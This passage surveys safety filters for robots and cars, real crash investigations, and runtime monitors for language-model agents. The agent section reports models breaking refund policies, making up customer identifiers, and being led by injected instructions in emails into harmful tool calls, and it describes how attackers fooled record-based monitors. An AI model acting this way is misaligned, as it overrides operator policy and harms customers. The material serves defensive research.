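| | SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | 80,000 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 257,500 |
| Simple robot, harder level | SPOWL | 13.7 | 4.8 | 140,000 |
| | SafeDreamer | 5.2 | 0 | 110,500 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 27.4 | 179.0 | 820,500 |
| Four-legged robot, easier level | SPOWL | 19.0 | 0.3 | 143,000 |
| | SafeDreamer | 1.1 | 0 | 130,000 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 27.9 | 72.6 | 329,500 |

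After training, SPOWL's four-legged robot was close to safe and still earned about two thirds of TD-MPC2's reward. But during training it incurred as much in safety penalties as the trained robot would in roughly 480,000 episodes. SafeDreamer's robot had a perfect final safety score on the same task, but it hardly reached any goals.

The experiments also show how excessive caution can slow learning. When Latyshev and colleagues used a fixed threshold, the early cost estimates were high because the policy was still unsafe, so the filter blocked most exploration. The agent began to learn quickly only after the estimates fell below the threshold. In this case the caution eased because the estimates depended on the agent's future behaviour as well as on the blocked action.

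Counting only the predicted costs of the next three steps allowed more exploration but missed later dangers. A cost limit of 1 per three-step plan could also allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. SPOWL replaces the fixed threshold with the average predicted cost of the safe policy's plans, so the threshold tightens as that policy improves. This improves the final result but still allows violations early in training.

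### Unfamiliar states and conformal calibration

The tests above took place in the same kind of environment as the training. In unfamiliar situations, a world model can be wrong without any sign of it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a forbidden area. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it placed the car somewhere safe, so a filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

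UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much their predictions disagree. It treats any transition with too much disagreement as a failure, so the filter also steers the agent away from unfamiliar situations.

Seo and colleagues use *conformal calibration* to decide how much disagreement is too much. In a simple version, an engineer records 99 ordinary runs, gives each a disagreement score, and sets the threshold at the 95th-lowest score. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being at or below the threshold, regardless of how well the networks perform.

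This guarantee limits false alarms, since the filter will recognise most familiar transitions as familiar. It doesn't cover how many unfamiliar transitions the filter will catch, because Seo and colleagues have no labelled examples of them to calibrate on. The ranking argument also requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the new run was equally likely to appear anywhere among the recorded ones. A run on ice does not meet this condition if all 99 recorded runs took place on dry ground.

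In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In their case study, the earlier filters, including UNISafe, let the car hit an obstacle. The networks disagreed little anywhere on the map because they had all learned from the same data and made the same mistake. Another filter, ACoFi, also missed the change because it compared its value function with a target computed from the same faulty world model.

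Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next observation. Their filter uses recent errors to set the radius of a region around the next prediction, then takes the lowest *V* in that region. In the slippery region the errors grew, the radius expanded, and the filter steered the car away in time. It also allowed fewer failures than the earlier filters in further tests in simulation and on hardware.

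The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, which updates its error setting after every step:

α ← α + λ(target − miss).

Here "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α, which enlarges the next radius, and each step without a miss shrinks it slightly. With a target of 10% and λ = 0.05, the share of misses is at most 29% over 100 steps and 11.9% over 1,000, however the environment changes.

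That result holds only if the radius can grow without limit. To avoid absurd predictions, Cao and Bansal cap the radius at a value calibrated on recorded runs, and their combined guarantee again assumes that new runs resemble those. The guarantee also limits only how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, and a single such step can cause a crash. The method detects a change only after it has begun to affect the car. This worked on the slippery patch, but it would not help a robot whose first sign of trouble is a fall.

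### Fitting a barrier and proving it

A neural network can also learn a control barrier function *h*, like the one for the car near the cliff. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, note that designers often do not know how large the safe set could be. Instead of designing *h* by hand, they can fit it to data, such as expert demonstrations.

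A fitted barrier can match all its data and still be wrong. Suppose test drives show the car needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 40 metres from 20. A simple learner draws a straight line through these two points and obtains *h* = *d* − 3*v* + 20, where *d* is the distance to the edge and *v* is the speed. At 30 metres per second, this function gives a stopping distance of 70 metres, but the car needs 90. If it starts braking with 70 metres left, it goes over the edge at about 14 metres per second.

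Trying to prove that the fitted *h* guarantees safety would reveal the mistake. At the edge of the safe set, some available action must keep *h* from falling. Under full braking, which slows the car by 5 metres per second every second, the fitted *h* changes at a rate of 15 − *v*, so it falls at any speed above 15, including 20, where it fitted the data perfectly. The correct function, *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, stays constant under full braking at every speed.

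Checking more samples cannot replace this argument. A grid with 100 values for each of a quadrotor's six state variables has a trillion points, and the condition could still fail between them. To rule that out, an engineer needs a limit on how sharply the dynamics and the learned function can change between points.

Reinforcement learning can also train the filter. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter receives a fixed penalty for each violation and another that grows with the square of its change to the controller's action. These penalties only discourage violations, so guaranteeing safety requires a separate analysis of the trained filter.

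*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* reports that research has shifted from model-based to model-free methods since 2017. It lists two open problems for Lyapunov functions, which certify stability much as barriers certify safety. One is whether a certificate remains valid when a network only approximates it, and the other is whether it remains valid when conditions change. In the car example, the proof depends on knowing how strong the brakes are, so even the correct barrier fails once they wear down.

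## Where has each approach failed when tested side by side or put to use?

A fair comparison of a hard override and a learned constraint requires the same task and the same definition of a violation for both. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compares them this way on simulated machines that have to stay balanced. At each decision, the agent chooses an action and how long to hold it, up to 0.32 or 0.4 seconds depending on the machine. Longer holds earn more reward because they save communication, but the machine drifts in the meantime.

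Before each action, a program uses the equations of motion to predict how far the machine will tilt. In one version, a backup controller takes over whenever the predicted tilt passes a threshold, and it then updates at the shortest interval. In the other, the agent only receives a penalty, and a Lagrangian method adjusts its size.

The table shows the share of time the Lagrangian agents spent beyond the threshold. "Best" refers to the saved version of the agent with the highest average reward per step.

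| Task | Tilt threshold | Tilt that ends the run | Violations, best version | Violations, end of training | Average wait, Lagrangian (best) | Average wait, override (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.6° | 60° | 8.0% | 43.5% | 0.30 s | 0.39 s |
| Pole on a cart | 12° | 12° | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.15 s | 0.31 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 9.6° | 30° | 35.4% | 59.4% | 0.19 s | 0.28 s |

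The override agents had no violations on any of the three tasks. They also waited longer, because the backup would step in if they waited too long, whereas the Lagrangian agents had to learn to be cautious. The override replaced about 2% of actions for the best version of the quadrotor agent, but 12% by the end of training.

The quadrotor commits a violation when it exceeds 9.6 degrees, but it could spend a third of its time beyond that angle without ever reaching 30 degrees and crashing. For the pole on a cart, the violation rate understates failures. The run ends at the same angle that counts as a violation, so an agent that drops the pole has little time to accumulate violations. Many runs of the final Lagrangian agents ended early even though their violation rate was only 0.3%.

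### What the override was given

Both versions used the equations of motion to predict danger, but only the override version had a controller that could respond to the prediction. Haroon and colleagues were able to compute this controller from the same equations because every task was to return to one known resting position. They exclude navigation and systems with unknown dynamics from the method's scope. The test also counted violations at exactly the tilt that triggers the override, so it measured what the override was built to prevent.

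The quadrotor agent's Lagrangian result is also unusually bad for this kind of method. In the CRAX tests, the plain multiplier nearly always stayed within its limit, whereas the quadrotor agent had a limit of 0.01 and its best result was still about 35 times that. This suggests that this combination of learner, reward and penalty worked poorly, but it does not show that every learned constraint would do as badly.

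Haroon and colleagues describe the override's figure of zero as guaranteed "by construction", but they prove only that, in a simplified linear model, the backup never increases a combined measure of the machine's deviation from rest. They note that a single quantity such as tilt can still grow temporarily while the combined measure falls. Keeping the tilt below the threshold therefore also depends on accurate prediction.

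The override lost its advantage on a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions. With a different learning algorithm, SAC, the Lagrangian agent had no violations and waited slightly longer than the override agent. The backup controller was not certified for this machine either. In the linear model, deviations under the backup eventually grow by about 19% per update, even at the shortest interval. The override never fired in these tests, so they don't show whether it would have helped.

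### When the supplied model was wrong

Haroon and colleagues also changed the machines' masses by up to 30% without updating the safeguard. A classical method, which calculates each waiting time from the equations, lost control of the pendulum and the pole on a cart when they were 30% lighter than expected. The learned agents with the override remained stable. On the lighter cart, the override replaced 14% of actions, and the average wait fell by 37%. The backup had enough margin to tolerate this error, and the agent had learned to shorten its waits when the machine drifted.

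In the mine and Seaquest experiments of Georgescu and colleagues, the supplied model was wrong in a way that margins could not compensate for. They tested fixed and adaptive shields and two learned constraint methods, CPO and PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, in the same changed environments. All four methods in the table followed the rules in every run during training.

| Method | Mine: rules followed after the change | Seaquest: rules followed after the change | Seaquest: reward after the change |
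|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shield | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | 59 |
| CPO | 1% | 100% | 20 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 1% | 100% | 22 |

In the mine, the learned methods failed almost as completely as the fixed shield. Methane and high water had never occurred together in training, so the agents had no experience of the conflict. The test was also harsh, because it scored the agents against repaired rules they had never been given.

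In Seaquest, the learned methods stayed safe when the submarine began losing oxygen faster, but the fixed shield did not. The learned methods had become cautious enough to survive the change, though this caution lowered their scores from the start. During training they earned about 20 points, compared with at least 224 for the shielded agents.

Georgescu and colleagues built another shield with the correct oxygen model from the start. It kept the submarine safe in every test run and earned 76 points. The fixed shield therefore failed because of its model, not because shielding was unsuited to the game.

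### Evidence from real crashes

Accident investigations show what happens outside simulators, where sensors fail and people are part of the system. The three cases below involve an Uber test car, a Cruise robotaxi and Boeing's 737 MAX. None of their safeguards was a formal shield, so the crashes do not contradict any theorem about shields, but they do show how the assumptions behind such theorems can be false. The investigations cannot show how often a safeguard works, because they do not cover trips that ended safely.

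### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. Under the software's limits on braking, it could have stopped in about 40 metres.

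The software was not designed to account for jaywalkers, and it labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way as she walked into its path.

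Uber's software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and could no longer stop in time. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The software then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Its design did not allow full braking just to soften an unavoidable collision, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

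The human operator was meant to be the fallback, but was looking at a phone and received no alert when the suppression began. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking.

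The most important missing knowledge was about how people move. A conformant abstraction would have had to include pedestrians who cross anywhere, and a shield built on it would have slowed the car much earlier. But if the abstraction assumed that any pedestrian could step out at any moment, the car would also have to drive very slowly past every busy pavement. The designer would need to assume a limit on how fast people can enter the road, and have evidence that the limit is right. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its label changes and to brake fully even when a collision is unavoidable. It also made Volvo's safety systems available again.

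### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

After a collision, Cruise's driverless cars either stayed where they were or pulled over out of traffic. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then pulled forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with her underneath.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and making an emergency stop according to who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Cruise also commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car had tracked the pedestrian's position inaccurately. As a result, the software classified the collision as a side impact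 and chose to pull over.

A second error then prolonged the manoeuvre. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to pull over, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for another place to stop.

The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term only means a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option. A parked car may be in a safe final state, but driving to a place to park was unsafe in this case. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, before its remote assistance staff could assess the scene.

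A much simpler check eventually stopped the car. The pedestrian's legs were obstructing the left rear wheel, so it had turned by a different amount from the others, and this mismatch triggered a stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check worked like a runtime monitor with a narrow rule and needed no information about pedestrians. But it triggered about four seconds after the car had started moving again, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

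Road testing was unlikely to reveal this fault. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over five million miles before its first pedestrian injury. At the estimated rates, it had a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million miles without encountering the fault. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the car would have stayed where it was with the update.

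### A learned forecast before the collision

Cruise's car also relied on machine learning to judge whether a pedestrian would be in its way. The pedestrian walked across the Cruise car's lane before the human driver hit her. According to Koopman, a learned predictor forecast that she would be gone by the time the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph in the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane.

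She left the lane in time, as forecast, but then stopped in front of the car in the next lane. The Cruise software did not account for a possible collision between the two, even though the paths it predicted for them were consistent with one. Koopman adds that California law requires drivers to reduce speed for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If Cruise had enforced that as a fixed rule, its car would have been going more slowly, although this might not have prevented the collision.

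This case is limited evidence against learned safeguards. The predictor forecast where people would go but, unlike a safety critic, did not decide which actions were too dangerous. Exponent also concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided hitting her in the same circumstances. The case does show that a correct forecast of the most likely path can still support a risky decision when the danger comes from a less likely one.

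A recall summary, *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023), states that the software in 300 Cruise vehicles could also mispredict how articulated buses and tractor trailers move. The front and rear sections of these buses and trucks can follow different paths because they are joined by a pivot.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed an aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Like the F-16's Auto GCAS, it could act against the pilot's commands. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board (DW, *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash*, 2019). An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing another 157 people (Albright, *Case Study Lion Air 610*, 2019).

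Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash. One of them, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, was that MCAS relied on a single sensor for this angle. When the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly responded to a danger that did not exist.

Safeguards depend on correct information about the state, and this one did not receive it. A proof that pushing the nose down is the right response to a steep angle would not have helped, because the angle was not steep. Comparing the sensor with a second one could have revealed the fault, but not which sensor was wrong. With three sensors, a computer can usually ignore a reading that differs from the other two.

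The fallback was again human. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing had followed US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and Boeing had not tested repeated false activations in a flight simulator. The NTSB examined these assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), and said when it published its recommendations that the guidance gave manufacturers no clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts affect a pilot's response. Boeing's safety case therefore depended on an incorrect model of the pilots as well as a model of the aircraft.

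### Sorting the failures by cause

Too much caution can also cause accidents, so braking whenever there is doubt is not enough to make a car safe. In August 2024, Cruise recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles because it could make them brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. The recall summary, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), notes that this increases the risk of a crash. Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent this kind of needless braking.

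| Cause | Examples | Methods at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | Uber's software did not brake fully to soften an unavoidable collision | All, because a cost signal can leave out the same harm |
| Wrong model | Uber's design had no jaywalkers; the fixed Seaquest shield assumed slower oxygen loss | Shields, overrides and anything else that plans with a model |
| Wrong sensing | MCAS used one faulty sensor; Cruise's software misplaced the pedestrian | All |
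| Unsafe fallback | Cruise's car pulled over with a person underneath; Uber and Boeing relied on people to react in time | Any method that hands over control |
| Unfamiliar conditions | CPO and the Lagrangian agent had never seen methane and high water together | Mainly learned methods |
| Too much caution | Cruise's cars braked for traffic behind them; the learned methods earned little in Seaquest | All |

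In all three real cases, the designers had provided a fallback for the initial error, but the fallback depended on an assumption that failed in the same emergency. Cruise's tracking error would have mattered less if both possible responses had been safe with a person under the car. Uber's poor predictions would have mattered less if the operator had been attentive or Volvo's emergency braking had been switched on. The faulty Lion Air sensor would have mattered less if the pilots had been able to work out what was happening.

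A change that the designer did not foresee makes a supplied model wrong and also takes a learned policy outside its experience. The mine is the clearest example, since the fixed shield and the learned constraints both failed when methane and high water occurred together. The fault was easier to find in the shield because its designer had written down the broken assumption, so a monitor could check it. CPO and the Lagrangian agent depended on the same assumption, but it was only implicit in their training data, where no monitor could check it.

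## What can rules and learned safeguards guarantee for a language-model agent?

A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a terminal or a payment system. The model writes a *tool call*, which names a tool and supplies its inputs, and a separate program carries out the call and returns the result. In one conversation, for example, a customer-service agent might look up an order, check who placed it and issue a refund.

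Much of what a shield needs is missing for a language-model agent. The delivery robot had three ways to reach its goal, whereas a customer can ask the agent for anything. Companies write their rules in ordinary language, and nobody knows the probability of what a customer will type next or what a web page will contain. But software is easier to guard than a robot in one respect. The program that carries out tool calls receives each one as exact text before running it, so it can check every call and refuse any of them, whatever led the model to write them.

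### An instruction that nothing enforced

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe what can happen without such a check. They used τ-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks with a second language model playing the customer. In the retail tasks, the agent had instructions to send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. One customer had paid by credit card but wanted the refund sent to a PayPal account. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to send it there. With a check that compared the two payment methods, the agent refused and passed the customer to a human.

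This was a test with no real money at stake, but the same model broke the policy on other tasks too. On 17 retail tasks in which the customer wanted something the policy forbade, it followed the policy in four and fully carried out the forbidden request in five. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the policy in 12 of the 17.

### From a sentence to a blocked call

Consider the rule "no refund before identity is verified". Suppose the agent has a tool refund(*o*), which refunds order *o*, and a tool verify(*e*), which looks up an email address *e* and returns the matching customer. A first attempt at a formal rule might be:

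if the call at step *t* is refund(*o*), then some earlier call was verify(*e*).

A monitor for this rule needs only two states, "not verified" and "verified". But the rule doesn't say whose identity the agent has to verify. A better version adds a condition on the result:

if the call at step *t* is refund(*o*), then some earlier call was verify(*e*), and its result was the owner of *o*.

The checker gets the owner from the shop's database, not from the conversation. Suppose Ben placed order 17 and Ana placed order 18.

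| Step | Proposed call | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund order 17 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Verify Ana's email address | Allowed | Allowed |
| 3 | Refund order 17 | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | Refund order 18 | Allowed | Allowed |

At step 3, the first version would let Ana collect Ben's refund. The rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote for τ-bench have the same form as the second version. They allow the agent to open an order only after it has identified a customer, and only if the order exists and belongs to that customer.

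The second version still leaves gaps. If the shop also has a tool that issues store credit, the agent can pay Ben's money to Ana without calling the refund tool. It can also reveal Ben's address in an ordinary reply, which is not a tool call. And a successful lookup shows only that the email address belongs to a customer, so the person in the conversation could be someone else.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *The Verifier Tax* that agents sometimes made up identifying details that the customer had never given. These inventions accounted for over 93% of one small model's safety failures on retail tasks. A stricter rule could require every identifier in a tool call to come from the customer's messages or an earlier tool result. Sah and colleagues propose a check of this kind but did not test it.

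### Translating a whole policy

A real policy needs dozens of such rules. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft formal rules for three sets of tasks, then checked the drafts against the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per set and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules. When they later audited their results, they still found wrong or missing rules and fixed these errors.

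*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this translation the field's bottleneck. Its main evidence comes from a benchmark in which models turn descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o's output was well-formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model with extra training for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

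These figures probably understate how well a current model would translate a refund policy, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a planning problem contains far more than one rule. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the τ-bench retail policy into rules. A small agent using these rules did exactly as well as one using handwritten rules, although the generated rules contained some redundant checks. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one policy.

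A mistranslation is also hard to notice. The first version of the refund rule is well formed, and a monitor would enforce it exactly as written. The company would learn of the mistake only when somebody reread the rule or Ben complained.

### Checking calls as the model writes them

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, keeps a record of every call and its result. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. It then uses a solver, a program that decides whether formulas can all be true together. If no continuation of the record would satisfy the rules, Agent-C rejects the call. At step 1 of the example, the record contains a refund with nothing before it, and no later call can change that.

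Agent-C then has the model generate another call. If the model's weights are public, Agent-C can have it rewrite only the part of the call that caused the problem, but with a commercial model it has to request a whole new call. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C issues a harmless error call instead.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the record within the rules, assuming no other program changes the relevant data in the meantime. For a rule such as "send a confirmation after every refund", the guarantee covers only runs that end normally, because no monitor can force the agent to send anything.

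The table shows results on ordinary τ-bench tasks. With Agent-C, both models followed the rules in every run.

| Model | Tasks | Followed the rules without Agent-C | Finished the task within the rules without Agent-C | Finished the task within the rules with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
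| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The agents also finished slightly more tasks, probably because a rejected call led to a better one instead of ending the task. The gain was larger for weaker models. Qwen3-32B, an open model, finished 53.3% of retail tasks within the rules, up from 25.5%. Averaged over both sets of tasks, its runs took 44% longer than without any safeguard.

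### Forecasting danger from recorded runs

Agent-C has no model of what is likely to happen next. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns one from recorded runs. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

The designer picks a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether ten minutes have passed. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the recorded runs move from one state to another and builds a *Markov chain*, which is like an MDP without a choice of actions, because the probabilities already reflect the agent's behavior.

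In the stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned it on next in 31 of those cases (16.8%). ProbGuard adds one to the count of every move the designer considers possible, so that it doesn't treat unseen moves as impossible. With three such moves, the estimated probability of turning the stove on becomes 32/187, or 17.1%, and a possible move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/187.

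While an agent runs, ProbGuard uses the agent's current state to calculate the probability that it will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both responses on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
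| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting the agent at the strictest threshold prevented 94% of the unsafe outcomes, but also 82% of the task completions. Warning the agent at the same threshold preserved most of the completions, but the agent could ignore the warning.

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on simulated self-driving software, which does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, though only 0.01 seconds ahead in one scenario. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, where every safe drive also set off an alarm.

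None of these figures comes with a guarantee. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, but they calculate that certifying a household chain to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. Each chain describes one agent's behavior, so a company that switches to a new language model would have to record new runs.

### What the logs leave out

A monitor that works from past events needs a record of them. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing logs are good enough. They replayed published logs through MonPoly, an existing monitor, without running any agents. They used five general rules that require approval before any risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out or operating devices.

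The AgentDojo logs record agents that read emails or other content in which an attacker has planted instructions. The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on an agent based on GPT-4o, most of them before the final harmful call. But they also flagged 29.3% of 123 ordinary runs. The rules flagged the final harmful action in 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, which build up harm from seemingly innocent calls.

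At this false-alarm rate, a company with 1,000 ordinary tasks a day would have to review about 293 of them. Most of the false alarms occur because the logs contain no approvals. AgentDojo gives the agent one message at the start and no chance to ask for permission, so none of the 6,899 recorded runs of the GPT-4o agent includes an approval. A rule against transfers without approval therefore flags every transfer. On the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs.

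The results improved when a rule could use information in the logs. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule on moving money with one that flags only transfers to payees absent from the account's earlier records. False alarms on banking tasks fell from 44% to 24%, but the share of successful attacks flagged also fell, from 79% to 70%.

Even if its logic is correct, this rule can fail when an attacker can influence the records it relies on, much as a safeguard on the 737 MAX could fail when its single sensor was wrong. In a simulated attack, the monitor wrongly accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99%. When Kekatos and colleagues made the monitor trust only answers to lookups that the agent had requested, both figures fell to zero and the monitor still caught as many of the original attacks. They tested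 only one family of attacks.

An approval rule would be much more useful with logs like those from τ-bench, where the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. But τ-bench does not label attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not measure how many the rule would catch.

Some harm can't be detected from the agent's calls. On a third set of logs, R-Judge, the five rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records and also flagged 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the harm in these logs was in the text, such as leaked private details, false information or dangerous advice.

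### Does blocking unsafe steps lead to safe completion?

Sah and colleagues tested how agents respond when a safeguard blocks them, which replaying old logs cannot show. They did 2,970 live runs on τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the strictest version, the same model planned each step, wrote the call and then checked it against the policy. The checker caught up to 94% of calls that broke the rules, but the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation.

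Dantas and colleagues say the most consequential finding in their survey is that "enforcement reduces" safe completion. But the agents hardly ever completed tasks safely without a checker either.

| Model | Tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed safely, policy checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
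| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was therefore no rarer with the checker, but it was still uncommon. In nearly 85% of cases, a blocked agent found no safe alternative. The checker also doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models had to process.

Like other per-step risks, the risk of missing a forbidden call accumulates over a run. If the checker had an independent 94% chance of catching each forbidden call, an agent that proposed ten such calls would get at least one through in 46% of runs. The errors in this study were probably not independent, because the checker and the agent were the same model.

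Even a perfect checker can leave an agent unable to finish its task within the rules. For example, an airline agent could cancel a customer's ticket, which the policy allows, and then find that the policy forbids the replacement the customer wanted. Dantas and colleagues note that monitors for language-model agents give guarantees only for single steps or short sequences, and that the verified systems they found handle plans of 5 to 30 actions.

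Soteria, the system built by He and colleagues, checks a plan before the agent makes any tool calls. The language model writes a flowchart of tool calls and conditions. For each tool, the designer supplies a contract that states what the tool needs and what it returns. A theorem prover then checks that every path through the flowchart follows the rules and that no path leads to a dead end. In one example, a plan for cancelling a booking checked that the booking was less than 24 hours old but not whether the customer had already flown. The prover rejected the plan, and the model had to repair it.

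The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks every tool call. If the monitor blocks a call, the flowchart shows the agent what it can do next. The contracts amount to a small model of the environment that covers the tools but not the customer. If a tool returns something that violates its contract, Soteria stops the run because the proof no longer applies.

He and colleagues compared Soteria with other safeguards on 207 tasks. The table shows results on the 50 airline tasks for the weakest and strongest of the four models without a safeguard. AgentSpec is an earlier monitor with handwritten rules, and NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call.

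| Model | Safeguard | Runs without a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Policy in the prompt only | 58% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | NeMo Guardrails | 62% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | AgentSpec | 76% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Soteria | 100% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Policy in the prompt only | 82% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | NeMo Guardrails | 82% | 54% |
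| Claude Opus 4.6 | AgentSpec | 86% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Soteria | 100% | 88% |

Soteria had no violations on any of the 207 tasks with any of the four models. But when He and colleagues switched off the monitor and kept the verified plans, Gemini 3 Flash broke the rules in 42% of airline runs.

Soteria still lowered the completion rate on the hardest tasks, which involved long sequences of work with files and documents. Without a safeguard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of these tasks, but it completed only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, all within the rules. Soteria also raised this model's cost per airline task from 32 cents to 80 cents, because it writes a new plan after every message from the customer.

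*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that much simpler checks can also raise the success rate. These checks are short programs that compare a call's inputs with the database. Blocking a forbidden change can keep a task from failing, because the change might otherwise corrupt the data beyond repair.

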